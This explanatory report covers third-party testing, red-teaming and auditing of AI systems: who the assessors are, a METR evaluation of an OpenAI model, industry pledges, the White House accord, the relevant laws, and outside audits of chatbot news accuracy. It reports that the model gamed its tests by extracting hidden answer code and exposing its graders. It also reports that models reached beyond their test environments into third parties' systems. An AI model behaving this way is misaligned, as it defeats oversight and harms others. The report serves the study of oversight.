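# Third-party testing, red-teaming and auditing of AI systems

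## What is third-party testing of AI, and who does it?

Third-party testing of AI is the examination of AI systems by third-party assessors ("assessors" for short), who are people or organisations that neither build nor buy those systems. Some assessors ask a chatbot thousands of questions and count the wrong answers. Others try to persuade it to give dangerous help, set long tasks for AI agents (systems that work through many steps on a computer with little supervision), or read the internal documents in which a company argues that its model is safe. The systems range from public chatbots to models that only the developer's staff can use.

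The term "third-party" comes from auditing, where audits are conventionally classified by who conducts them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies this classification to AI. A company that checks its own product conducts a first-party audit. A customer or business partner conducts a second-party audit, or hires someone to do it, usually to check whether a supplier has kept to its contract. A city government that checks a facial recognition system for bias before buying it would be an example. An ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) defines the term more strictly, requiring that the auditor have no direct relationship with either the customer or the supplier.

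Many outside tests of AI would not meet ANSI's definition, because the assessor signs a contract with the developer and is sometimes paid by it. As Raji and colleagues note, some people call a paid consultant a third party, while others deny that such work is external oversight. Journalists, academics and nonprofits have no such ties, but their investigations are not conventionally considered audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* avoids this disagreement by using "third-party AI assessment" for every arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. The term is so broad that readers still need to find out who commissioned a particular test and who could have stopped its publication.

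### Evaluation, verification, red-teaming and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines terms for auditing frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Assessment covers both evaluation and verification.

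An audit is more demanding than an evaluation. In their definition, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. Unlike an evaluation, an audit therefore needs something to check against and must end in a judgement. For example, measuring how well a model finds software vulnerabilities is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when someone checks whether the score crosses a limit the company set for itself, and whether the company then did what it had promised.

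In everyday use, "evaluation" has the narrower meaning of a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are automated. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), describes these as repeatable tests that score each item without direct human judgement, often by having a second language model do the marking.

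Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the frontier developers' industry body, describes this as adversarial testing, in which testers make structured attempts to get around a model's safeguards using techniques a malicious user might try. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this from asking experts to judge how capable a model is, since red-teaming stress-tests the safeguards. A successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attacker lacked skill or time.

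The meaning of "audit" is not settled. *Audit Cards* (2025) applies the word to all formalised evaluations of a model by an organisation, many of which Brundage and colleagues would call only evaluations. They write that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, does not yet exist, but they also count one review by the nonprofit METR among the first audits at the lowest of their four "AI Assurance Levels", a scale of confidence in an audit's conclusions. METR has been more cautious about the word, writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a general statement about its work, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything.

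Each of these activities produces a different kind of record. An evaluation produces transcripts of what the model did on each task, with scores attached. Red-teaming produces a set of successful attacks, with the prompts used and the outputs that resulted. An outsider who finds that a public product fails in a specific, reproducible way can send the developer a flaw report. Reviewers of a company's safety case write prose findings about risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, examined part of a February 2026 risk report by the developer Anthropic, and the reviewers had a draft of an internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. An audit report states the audit's scope, its conclusions and the conditions under which they hold, and a certification firm may also issue a certificate. Much of this material stays private.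 Brundage and colleagues expect that even in a mature system, boards and executives would read the full audit report while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

### Who the assessors are

Some of the best-placed testers are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which since November 2024 has brought together nine countries and the European Union to agree on measurement methods. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports that CAISI hosted network members in San Diego in December 2025 to compare their practices for automated evaluations.

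METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the most prominent of the nonprofits. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts large amounts of free model use from them. METR lists 15 reports on model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. It produced twelve in partnership with the developer and the other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. Staff of all three organisations helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*.

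Commercial testers often measure how useful a model is more than how dangerous it is. Before the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis worked with Anthropic to test the model on 220 tasks modelled on professional work. The firm's *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) gives the model an Elo rating (a score borrowed from chess) of 1606, enough to beat OpenAI's flagship of December 2025 in about 70% of direct comparisons. Other firms specialise in risk, such as Irregular, which tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.

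Some third-party testers are accounting and certification firms, whose trade is older than AI testing. Brundage and colleagues draw a close parallel with accountancy: the system card, in which a developer describes a new model and its risks, corresponds to the financial statement, and the safety and security measures correspond to the internal controls an accountant would test. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, already sells accredited AI assurance, meaning that a higher body has formally recognised its competence. Its chief executive, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained of a "giant loophole" in a White House accord on outside assessments, a complaint that suits her company's business. Demand for such firms may rise quickly. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord's six signatories have made a voluntary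 commitment to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026.

Some assessors, including journalists, academics, and consumer and civil-rights groups, work without an invitation. They usually test what any customer can access, and they choose their own questions, so they can find problems that official testers have not looked for. Raji and colleagues give an example from facial recognition. NIST had the access and money to test commercial systems regularly, but for years it did not measure how they performed on different groups of people. It began to do so only after the Gender Shades audit by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group. NIST then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

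Individual red-teamers are the least organized group. They attack public systems out of curiosity, in contests, or through bug bounties, in which a company pays people who report flaws, and pays more for more serious ones.

### One test, from contract to publication

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI flagship model, is an example of outside testing with the developer's cooperation. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). Excerpts OpenAI has published from contracts of this kind allow the assessor to publish research only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved it in writing. The outputs of an unreleased model and the terms of the agreement are confidential. OpenAI offers every assessor payment or free use of its models, regardless of the result. Some assessors decline, and METR takes no payment.

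OpenAI then gave METR access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. METR received the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model), a "railfree" version, presumably one with safeguards removed, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. It also got a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. Assessors with this sort of access have to keep some information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

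METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated, at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same agent set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it added code to its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it.

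The result depended on how METR scored the cheating. When METR counted those attempts as failures, its standard method, the time horizon was about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised it beyond 270 hours, outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not endorse any of these figures. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

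Before publication, METR needed approval of the draft from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. Both sides informally understood that the staff would check for confidential material and not interfere with conclusions about safety. METR says it did not change any conclusions or soften any wording as a result of the review. However, it notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion based on non-public information, so it warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

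METR published the results of its outside test of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026. OpenAI's own report on the model, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), is dated 9 July. OpenAI states that the model falls short of its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR found that it falls short of "Critical", the level above, so its test does not confirm OpenAI's stronger claim.

In other engagements, outsiders mainly review the developer's tests rather than run their own. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. Few outsiders could have repeated such an expensive experiment, so OpenAI had assessors review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response, and recorded which recommendations it had rejected and why. The Frontier Model Forum calls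 this kind of work "confirmation" and contrasts it with tests like METR's, in which outsiders use their own methods. Only the second kind can catch a problem that the developer's whole approach misses.

### Why outsiders at all

Developers know their systems better than anyone and have far more computing power to test them with, but they also want to sell them. The argument for outside testing starts from this conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Raji and colleagues cite cases in which insiders raised problems without success. Google dismissed researchers and blocked publication of their critique of large language models, a technology that later became central to its products, and Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

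Confidentiality is the other reason for third-party testing. Companies have good reasons to withhold some of the evidence for their claims, because a full description of a safeguard also helps people who want to defeat it. Readers can't check evidence that isn't published, so someone has to examine it on their behalf. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) made this case early. It proposed giving auditors privileged and secured access, but acknowledged that there were not yet established techniques for auditing AI.

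The need has grown since. METR wrote of GPT-5.6 Sol that if later models misbehaved less, they might only have learned to evade detection, and that a conventional test before release could not distinguish this from a real improvement. This concern motivates the call for embedded assessments, in which outside staff work inside the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks every frontier company to accept such assessments.

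Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision to government testing, because they doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep pace with the technology. Several of these writers work for organisations that would carry out such audits, which is a reason to read the proposal with some care. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies being tested, is less enthusiastic. It wants outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to internal work, and points out that few organisations can do it well and that their results are hard to compare without common standards.

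The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. A company can also use an outsider's method for its own ends. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address how Clearview had obtained its photos of people's faces, which was the subject of numerous legal actions.

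## How fast is outside testing growing, and who requires it?

Nobody keeps a central register of outside tests of AI systems, so anyone who wants to know how fast they are growing has to work from partial records. One of the most useful is the dated list that METR keeps of its own model evaluations, which marks whether the developer took part. Sorted by year, the 15 reports look like this:

| Year | With the developer | Without any company | Total |
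|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 2026 (to September) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the table, METR's output triples each year and then appears to collapse, probably because of what METR chose to do in 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its supporters covering March to June, argues that the usual practice of assessing one model at release is a poor way to catch misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). METR considers assessing a whole company at regular intervals much more promising.

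METR carried out the first such exercise in February and March 2026, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to non-public information about how those companies use them. It used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and incidents the companies had privately reported to it. One of its researchers also spent weeks working inside Anthropic. A second exercise ran from August to October. The table includes neither exercise, although each was surely more work than testing a single model. It also leaves out METR's reviews of several companies' own risk assessments.

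The list is also narrow, since all twelve reports that METR produced with a developer concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Meta appear only in the company-wide exercises. No xAI model appears, although xAI has given METR free access to its models. The three reports on Chinese models date from February to June 2025, and METR needed no permission to test those models because anyone can download them.

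Developers' reports on new models give another rough measure, because they name the outsiders who tested each one. In its system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, OpenAI named one outside organisation, the Alignment Research Center, that had tested whether the model could act autonomously in dangerous ways. The center's evaluations team later became METR. OpenAI also recruited more than 50 individual experts. For GPT-4o, in August 2024, it named METR and Apollo Research and used more than 100 outside red-teamers. The system card for GPT-5, a year later, credits at least six organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Irregular (then called Pattern Labs), the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and the British and American government institutes. By then, the number of individual testers had passed 400. That is rapid growth over 29 months, but it is only one company's record, and being named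 in a system card does not show how long a tester had with the model.

Figures for money and staff are less complete. The British government gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023, and the US Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the body that became CAISI. METR received $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme. The main assessors started with very different amounts of money, but a growth rate can't be calculated from these sums. METR says in its progress report that it hired researchers, converted contractors to full-time staff and appointed an experienced chief operating officer, but it doesn't give a headcount.

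All of these counts miss unpublished tests. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a developer can hold a contractual veto over publication, and an assessment the developer blocked would not appear on any list. The counts also leave out most work by journalists, academics and consumer groups. Most importantly, they don't measure the share of models that outsiders examine. That share could fall even as the number of outside tests rises, because developers now release models much more often than they did in 2023.

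### The September pledges

Until the autumn of 2026, outside testing of frontier models in the United States depended largely on what each developer agreed to for each model. In September, the heads of the largest companies began to endorse a more permanent arrangement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on the morning of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies should pace the development of the most capable models. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed by early afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening. Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about the technology.

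In his essay, Amodei called on frontier developers to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, access badges and company laptops, so that they could monitor safety practices from inside, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum and others call this embedded assessment. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was committing to it immediately, whatever its rivals did. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

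The other endorsements were looser. The AI Evaluator Forum lists five company heads as having called for embedded evaluators: Amodei, Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. But Hassabis wrote only that the essay pointed in the right direction and that the details needed working through. Musk proposed a different arrangement a few days later. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to let rivals test their models before release. A rival would have the skill and computing power that many nonprofits lack, but it would also have a commercial interest in the result, which outside testing is supposed to remove.

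A third idea was an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment. Rubio-Licht cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one. Hassabis had proposed such a body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers in the United States. The companies' talks began before the September alarm, so the pledges partly sped up work already under way.

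Berkowitz noted at the time that the companies had yet to agree on what "embedded third-party evaluators" meant, and suggested that publicly putting safety first might be their only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Six days after Amodei's essay, the Evaluator Forum published its letter, in what reads as an attempt to define the term before the companies did. The letter's minimum conditions include that a developer should host several evaluation organisations, give them the same access as its own senior risk staff, and not retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions. The Forum offers its own standard, AEF-1, as an example of suitable terms and points to early adoption in work by METR, Transluce and SecureBio, but concedes that such standards need far more work.

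### The White House accord

The other large change of 2026 came from the White House, which until then had resisted new safety rules. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Musk's company, now part of SpaceX). Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella had supported embedded evaluators two weeks earlier.

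*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord's four "layers" of controls and audits. First, each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. These should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other people's systems. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should do the same. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

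The concern about break-ins was topical because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached outside their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering third parties' systems without authorisation.

The third layer matters most here, but its requirements are modest. The outsider assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Because the company designs those controls and decides what they are intended to do, an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control was working as intended. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also leaves open which kind of work a company must commission, and the accord does not specify what qualifies someone to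 do it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no mechanism for enforcing it, and Trump told reporters that it was hard for anybody to come in and get into such complex models (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the accord as formalising self-regulation but notes that its reference to future "laws or regulations" keeps a tougher regime possible. The signatories were also guarded, with both Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg describing it as a start.

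At first the accord had no dates. The administration assigned the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI task force starts work*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents or inadequate fixes. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its meeting, so it is unclear what it could do to a company that ignored the warning.

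The task force set the dates when it met the six companies on 3 December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The fifth commitment is softer, as each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

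All five pledges are voluntary, and none sets a date by which an auditor must finish an audit. The steps are also in an awkward order, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check, and the board committee may meet to review compliance before the auditor has found anything. Still, six companies hiring auditors within a month would be a real expansion of outside testing. METR's reports with developers covered only two companies in three and a half years, and outside auditors have rarely examined Nvidia's or SpaceX's AI work publicly.

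### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main laws on frontier models require much less outside assessment than the pledges might suggest.

| Law | Companies covered | Role of outside assessors | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Expected under the Code of Practice, with exceptions; the Commission can also appoint its own experts | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
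| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Disclosure only | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Disclosure only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside testing. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate such a model and carry out adversarial testing, but the Act does not oblige it to bring in outsiders. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models as a way for companies to show that they comply. Companies that sign it agree to have adequately qualified, independent external evaluators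 test their models for systemic risks before release, and to give outside evaluators free access afterwards.

The Code's requirement for external evaluation has two exceptions that could cover a lot of models. A company can skip the evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and could not find one. The second exception is understandable when so few organisations can do the work, but it lets a shortage of assessors weaken the rule. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025. It still has to comply with the Act but can propose its own way of doing so. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitment to external evaluators.

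Whether or not a company has signed, the Commission's AI Office can also evaluate its model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an API or to the source code. A company that refuses can face the same fines as one that breaks the main obligations. The Commission has been able to impose fines on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The AI Act has a separate system in which approved outside "notified bodies" certify certain high-risk products, such as some biometric systems, but that system does not cover general-purpose models as such.

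California took a different approach with SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and imposes heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million. Each of these larger developers must publish a safety framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved, but it could lawfully report that they were not involved at all.

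The law makes outside testing binding only when a large developer promises it in its own published framework. If the developer then skips the testing, it breaks the law and the state attorney general can seek a fine. This gives companies a reason to keep such promises vague. The fines are also small. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of exactly $500 million, compared with 3% in Europe, and it is negligible for the largest developers. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits by independent third parties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

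New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian model closely after amendments agreed between the governor and the legislature. It adds a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and higher fines for repeated violations. Like SB 53 it asks for disclosure of outside assessment and leaves the decision to the company. (New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but that is a separate local law.)

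The most direct federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development processes. The bill would turn the September pledge into a legal duty. OpenAI backs it, according to a Politico report that Rubio-Licht cites. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that even mandatory testing could become "a checkbox exercise" without measurement standards, channels for reporting failures and an obligation to fix what assessors find.

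The bill's prospects depend partly on President Trump, whose position has shifted. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a White House ceremony because of his concerns about a similar policy. By the end of September he was telling AI companies to police themselves and, Duball reports, still opposed federal legislation, while Congress could not agree on what such a law should contain.

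## What do outside tests of public AI products find?

Outsiders don't need a contract, a pledge or a law to test a public AI product, although uninvited testing carries some legal risk. They type in questions, save the answers and have people mark them. This is a black-box audit, in which the assessor sees only the system's inputs and outputs. Recent audits of popular chatbots have reported failure rates from 10% to 90%. Much of that range comes from which questions the auditors chose and how they defined failure.

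### How to audit a chatbot from outside

The auditor starts by choosing prompts. Common questions give some idea of how often people get a bad answer, while questions about known weak spots show how the product handles hard cases. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, led the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. It used 30 questions from real audience searches, chosen without regard to difficulty. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, instead takes its prompts from a catalogue of provably false claims, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

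Some auditors also pose as a particular kind of user. In a persona test, a researcher might open an account with a 13-year-old's birth date and try to write like a 13-year-old. This checks protections for children without exposing a real child to the answers, but an adult following a script may not write much like a teenager.

Auditors next choose whether to test through the consumer app or the API. Through an API, a program can send thousands of prompts cheaply and often specify the exact model. But the app may add web search, age settings or safety messages that the API lacks, so the same model can behave differently in each. Auditors who use the app get closer to what customers see, but usually have to enter every prompt by hand.

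Chatbots can also answer the same question differently each time, so a single run may mislead. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The resulting report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that a model could get a question wrong one day and right the next. Even this much repetition can miss rare failures.

Finally, people score the answers, and the scoring rule can change the result more than the choice of product. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, the failure rate rose to 90%.

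### News answers

The broadcasters' study is the largest of the news audits to use human markers throughout. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They started a new chat for each question. Without knowing which product each answer came from, 271 journalists marked 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, opinion presented as fact, and editorialising. They counted an accuracy issue as "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

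The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Some errors were basic. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Copilot's own answer included the date of his death.

Gemini raised the 45% average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three products. Without Gemini, the average would be about 34%. Nearly all of the gap came from sourcing, where Gemini had a significant issue in 72% of answers, often because it gave no usable link. All four products had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, between 18% and 22%.

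Results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing issues, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. A different set of 30 questions could easily have produced a very different average.

Two unusual features of the design probably affected the results in opposite directions. Every prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would do. This could lead an assistant to cite unsuitable material. Gemini, for example, used a satirical Radio France segment to answer a serious question about Elon Musk. The broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that many of them use to keep AI assistants off their sites, so the assistants may have had better material than usual. The EBU reports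 that the instruction did not stop assistants from using other publishers, and that the journalists did not penalise them for doing so. Even so, the accuracy figure is probably a better guide to everyday use than the sourcing figure.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its own results give some idea of progress. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362) to 37% (of 237). Gemini improved most on accuracy, with significant issues falling from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The first round had used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, so the comparison may understate the progress. But the BBC and its partners had to fix the questions further in advance the second time, so the test included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle worst. This may have made the later results look better.

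The broadcasters are not neutral, because they compete with AI assistants for audiences, want more control over how these products use their journalism, and are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws, as the EBU (2025) announced with the results. Hiding the product names protected against favouring one company, but not against marking them all harshly. The EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 45% figure at an event alongside a UN meeting on AI governance, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then the answers were more than a year old, and those from ChatGPT came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as the default model by October 2025.

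### False claims

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard attributes the rise to live web search. The chatbots had stopped declining to answer and were drawing on websites that included Russian propaganda.

The headline does not reflect the fall in non-answers, from 31% of prompts in August 2024 to none a year later. If the answers not marked false were sound, the share of prompts that received a good answer rose from 51% to 65%. A few months earlier, NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) had counted both false answers and non-answers as failures. By that measure, failures fell from 49% to 35%. However, among the prompts the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from about 26% to 35%.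 Whether the products got better or worse depends on how harmful a non-answer is compared with a false answer.

Euronews (2025) gives the results by product. Inflection's Pi did worst, with false claims in 57% of its answers, and Anthropic's Claude did best, with 10%. Four of the products also appear in the broadcasters' study, and the ranking is very different:

| Product | Any significant issue (EBU, May–June 2025) | Significant sourcing issue (EBU) | Repeated a false claim (NewsGuard, August 2025) |
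|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 17% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | about 35% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 40% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 47% |

Gemini ranks last in one audit and first in the other, while Perplexity ranks first in the one and last in the other. The rankings probably differ mainly because the audits measure different things, though companies had also updated some of the models between the two tests. A chatbot can reject a false story without linking to a source, or give neat links to a site that spreads it. Small samples also make individual scores unstable. The Decoder reports that Perplexity corrected every false claim in August 2024, then repeated almost half of them a year later.

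NewsGuard now publishes the audit quarterly. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims in January 2026 repeated them just over 28% of the time. The rate was 35% the previous August, but the January test used different claims and one more chatbot, so the drop is only weak evidence of progress. NewsGuard ran the same design again in May 2026.

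NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results because it helps companies deal with misinformation, and so benefits when misinformation looks like a serious problem. Its report pages invite readers to get in touch about working with the company. For the first year, it usually withheld the scores of individual products from the public. In June 2025 it offered a version that named the products to people who worked at AI companies, and that September it first published the named scores (NewsGuard, 2025). Its commercial interest doesn't make its figures wrong, but they are harder to check because readers have to fill in a form to get the full reports.

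NewsGuard got a more favourable result in a test it ran with the American public broadcaster NPR, one of the 22 participants in the EBU study. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots by hand.

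NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text, and reached the correct conclusion. It labelled answers that did only some of this "muddled" and treated them as failures. Even under this strict rule, the chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, which most audits don't do. For this comparison, it used a more lenient rule that counted only complete failures, such as a page of search results where every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, but the AI summaries that appear above those results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories they addressed, but Microsoft Bing's did not.

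Google objected that queries like these are "rare" and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. Google is right that the test doesn't measure how often a typical user reads propaganda. But NPR put the same queries to every product, so their rarity doesn't explain why AI summaries did worse than plain links. The objection about useful context is partly valid against the strict rule, which can fail an answer that ends up correct, but much weaker against the comparison with search engines, which counted only complete failures.

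The companies had better grounds to object to a trial that Full Fact began in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok through their APIs, then asked again after publication. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. For example, several models mistook an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window for a real photo. Full Fact does not say how many answers it collected, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

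OpenAI replied that the API is not the typical ChatGPT experience, and that the prompts had contained links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves. Both points matter, and a model that can't open an image has to guess what it shows. Google complained that Full Fact had used out-of-date models. This is true of the two Gemini 2.5 models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to Google's latest generation. Full Fact lists seven claims that Gemini 3.1 Pro got wrong before the fact checks appeared. Google added that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. By then Gemini could find the fact checks online, so the retest doesn't show what users would have read while the claims were still spreading.

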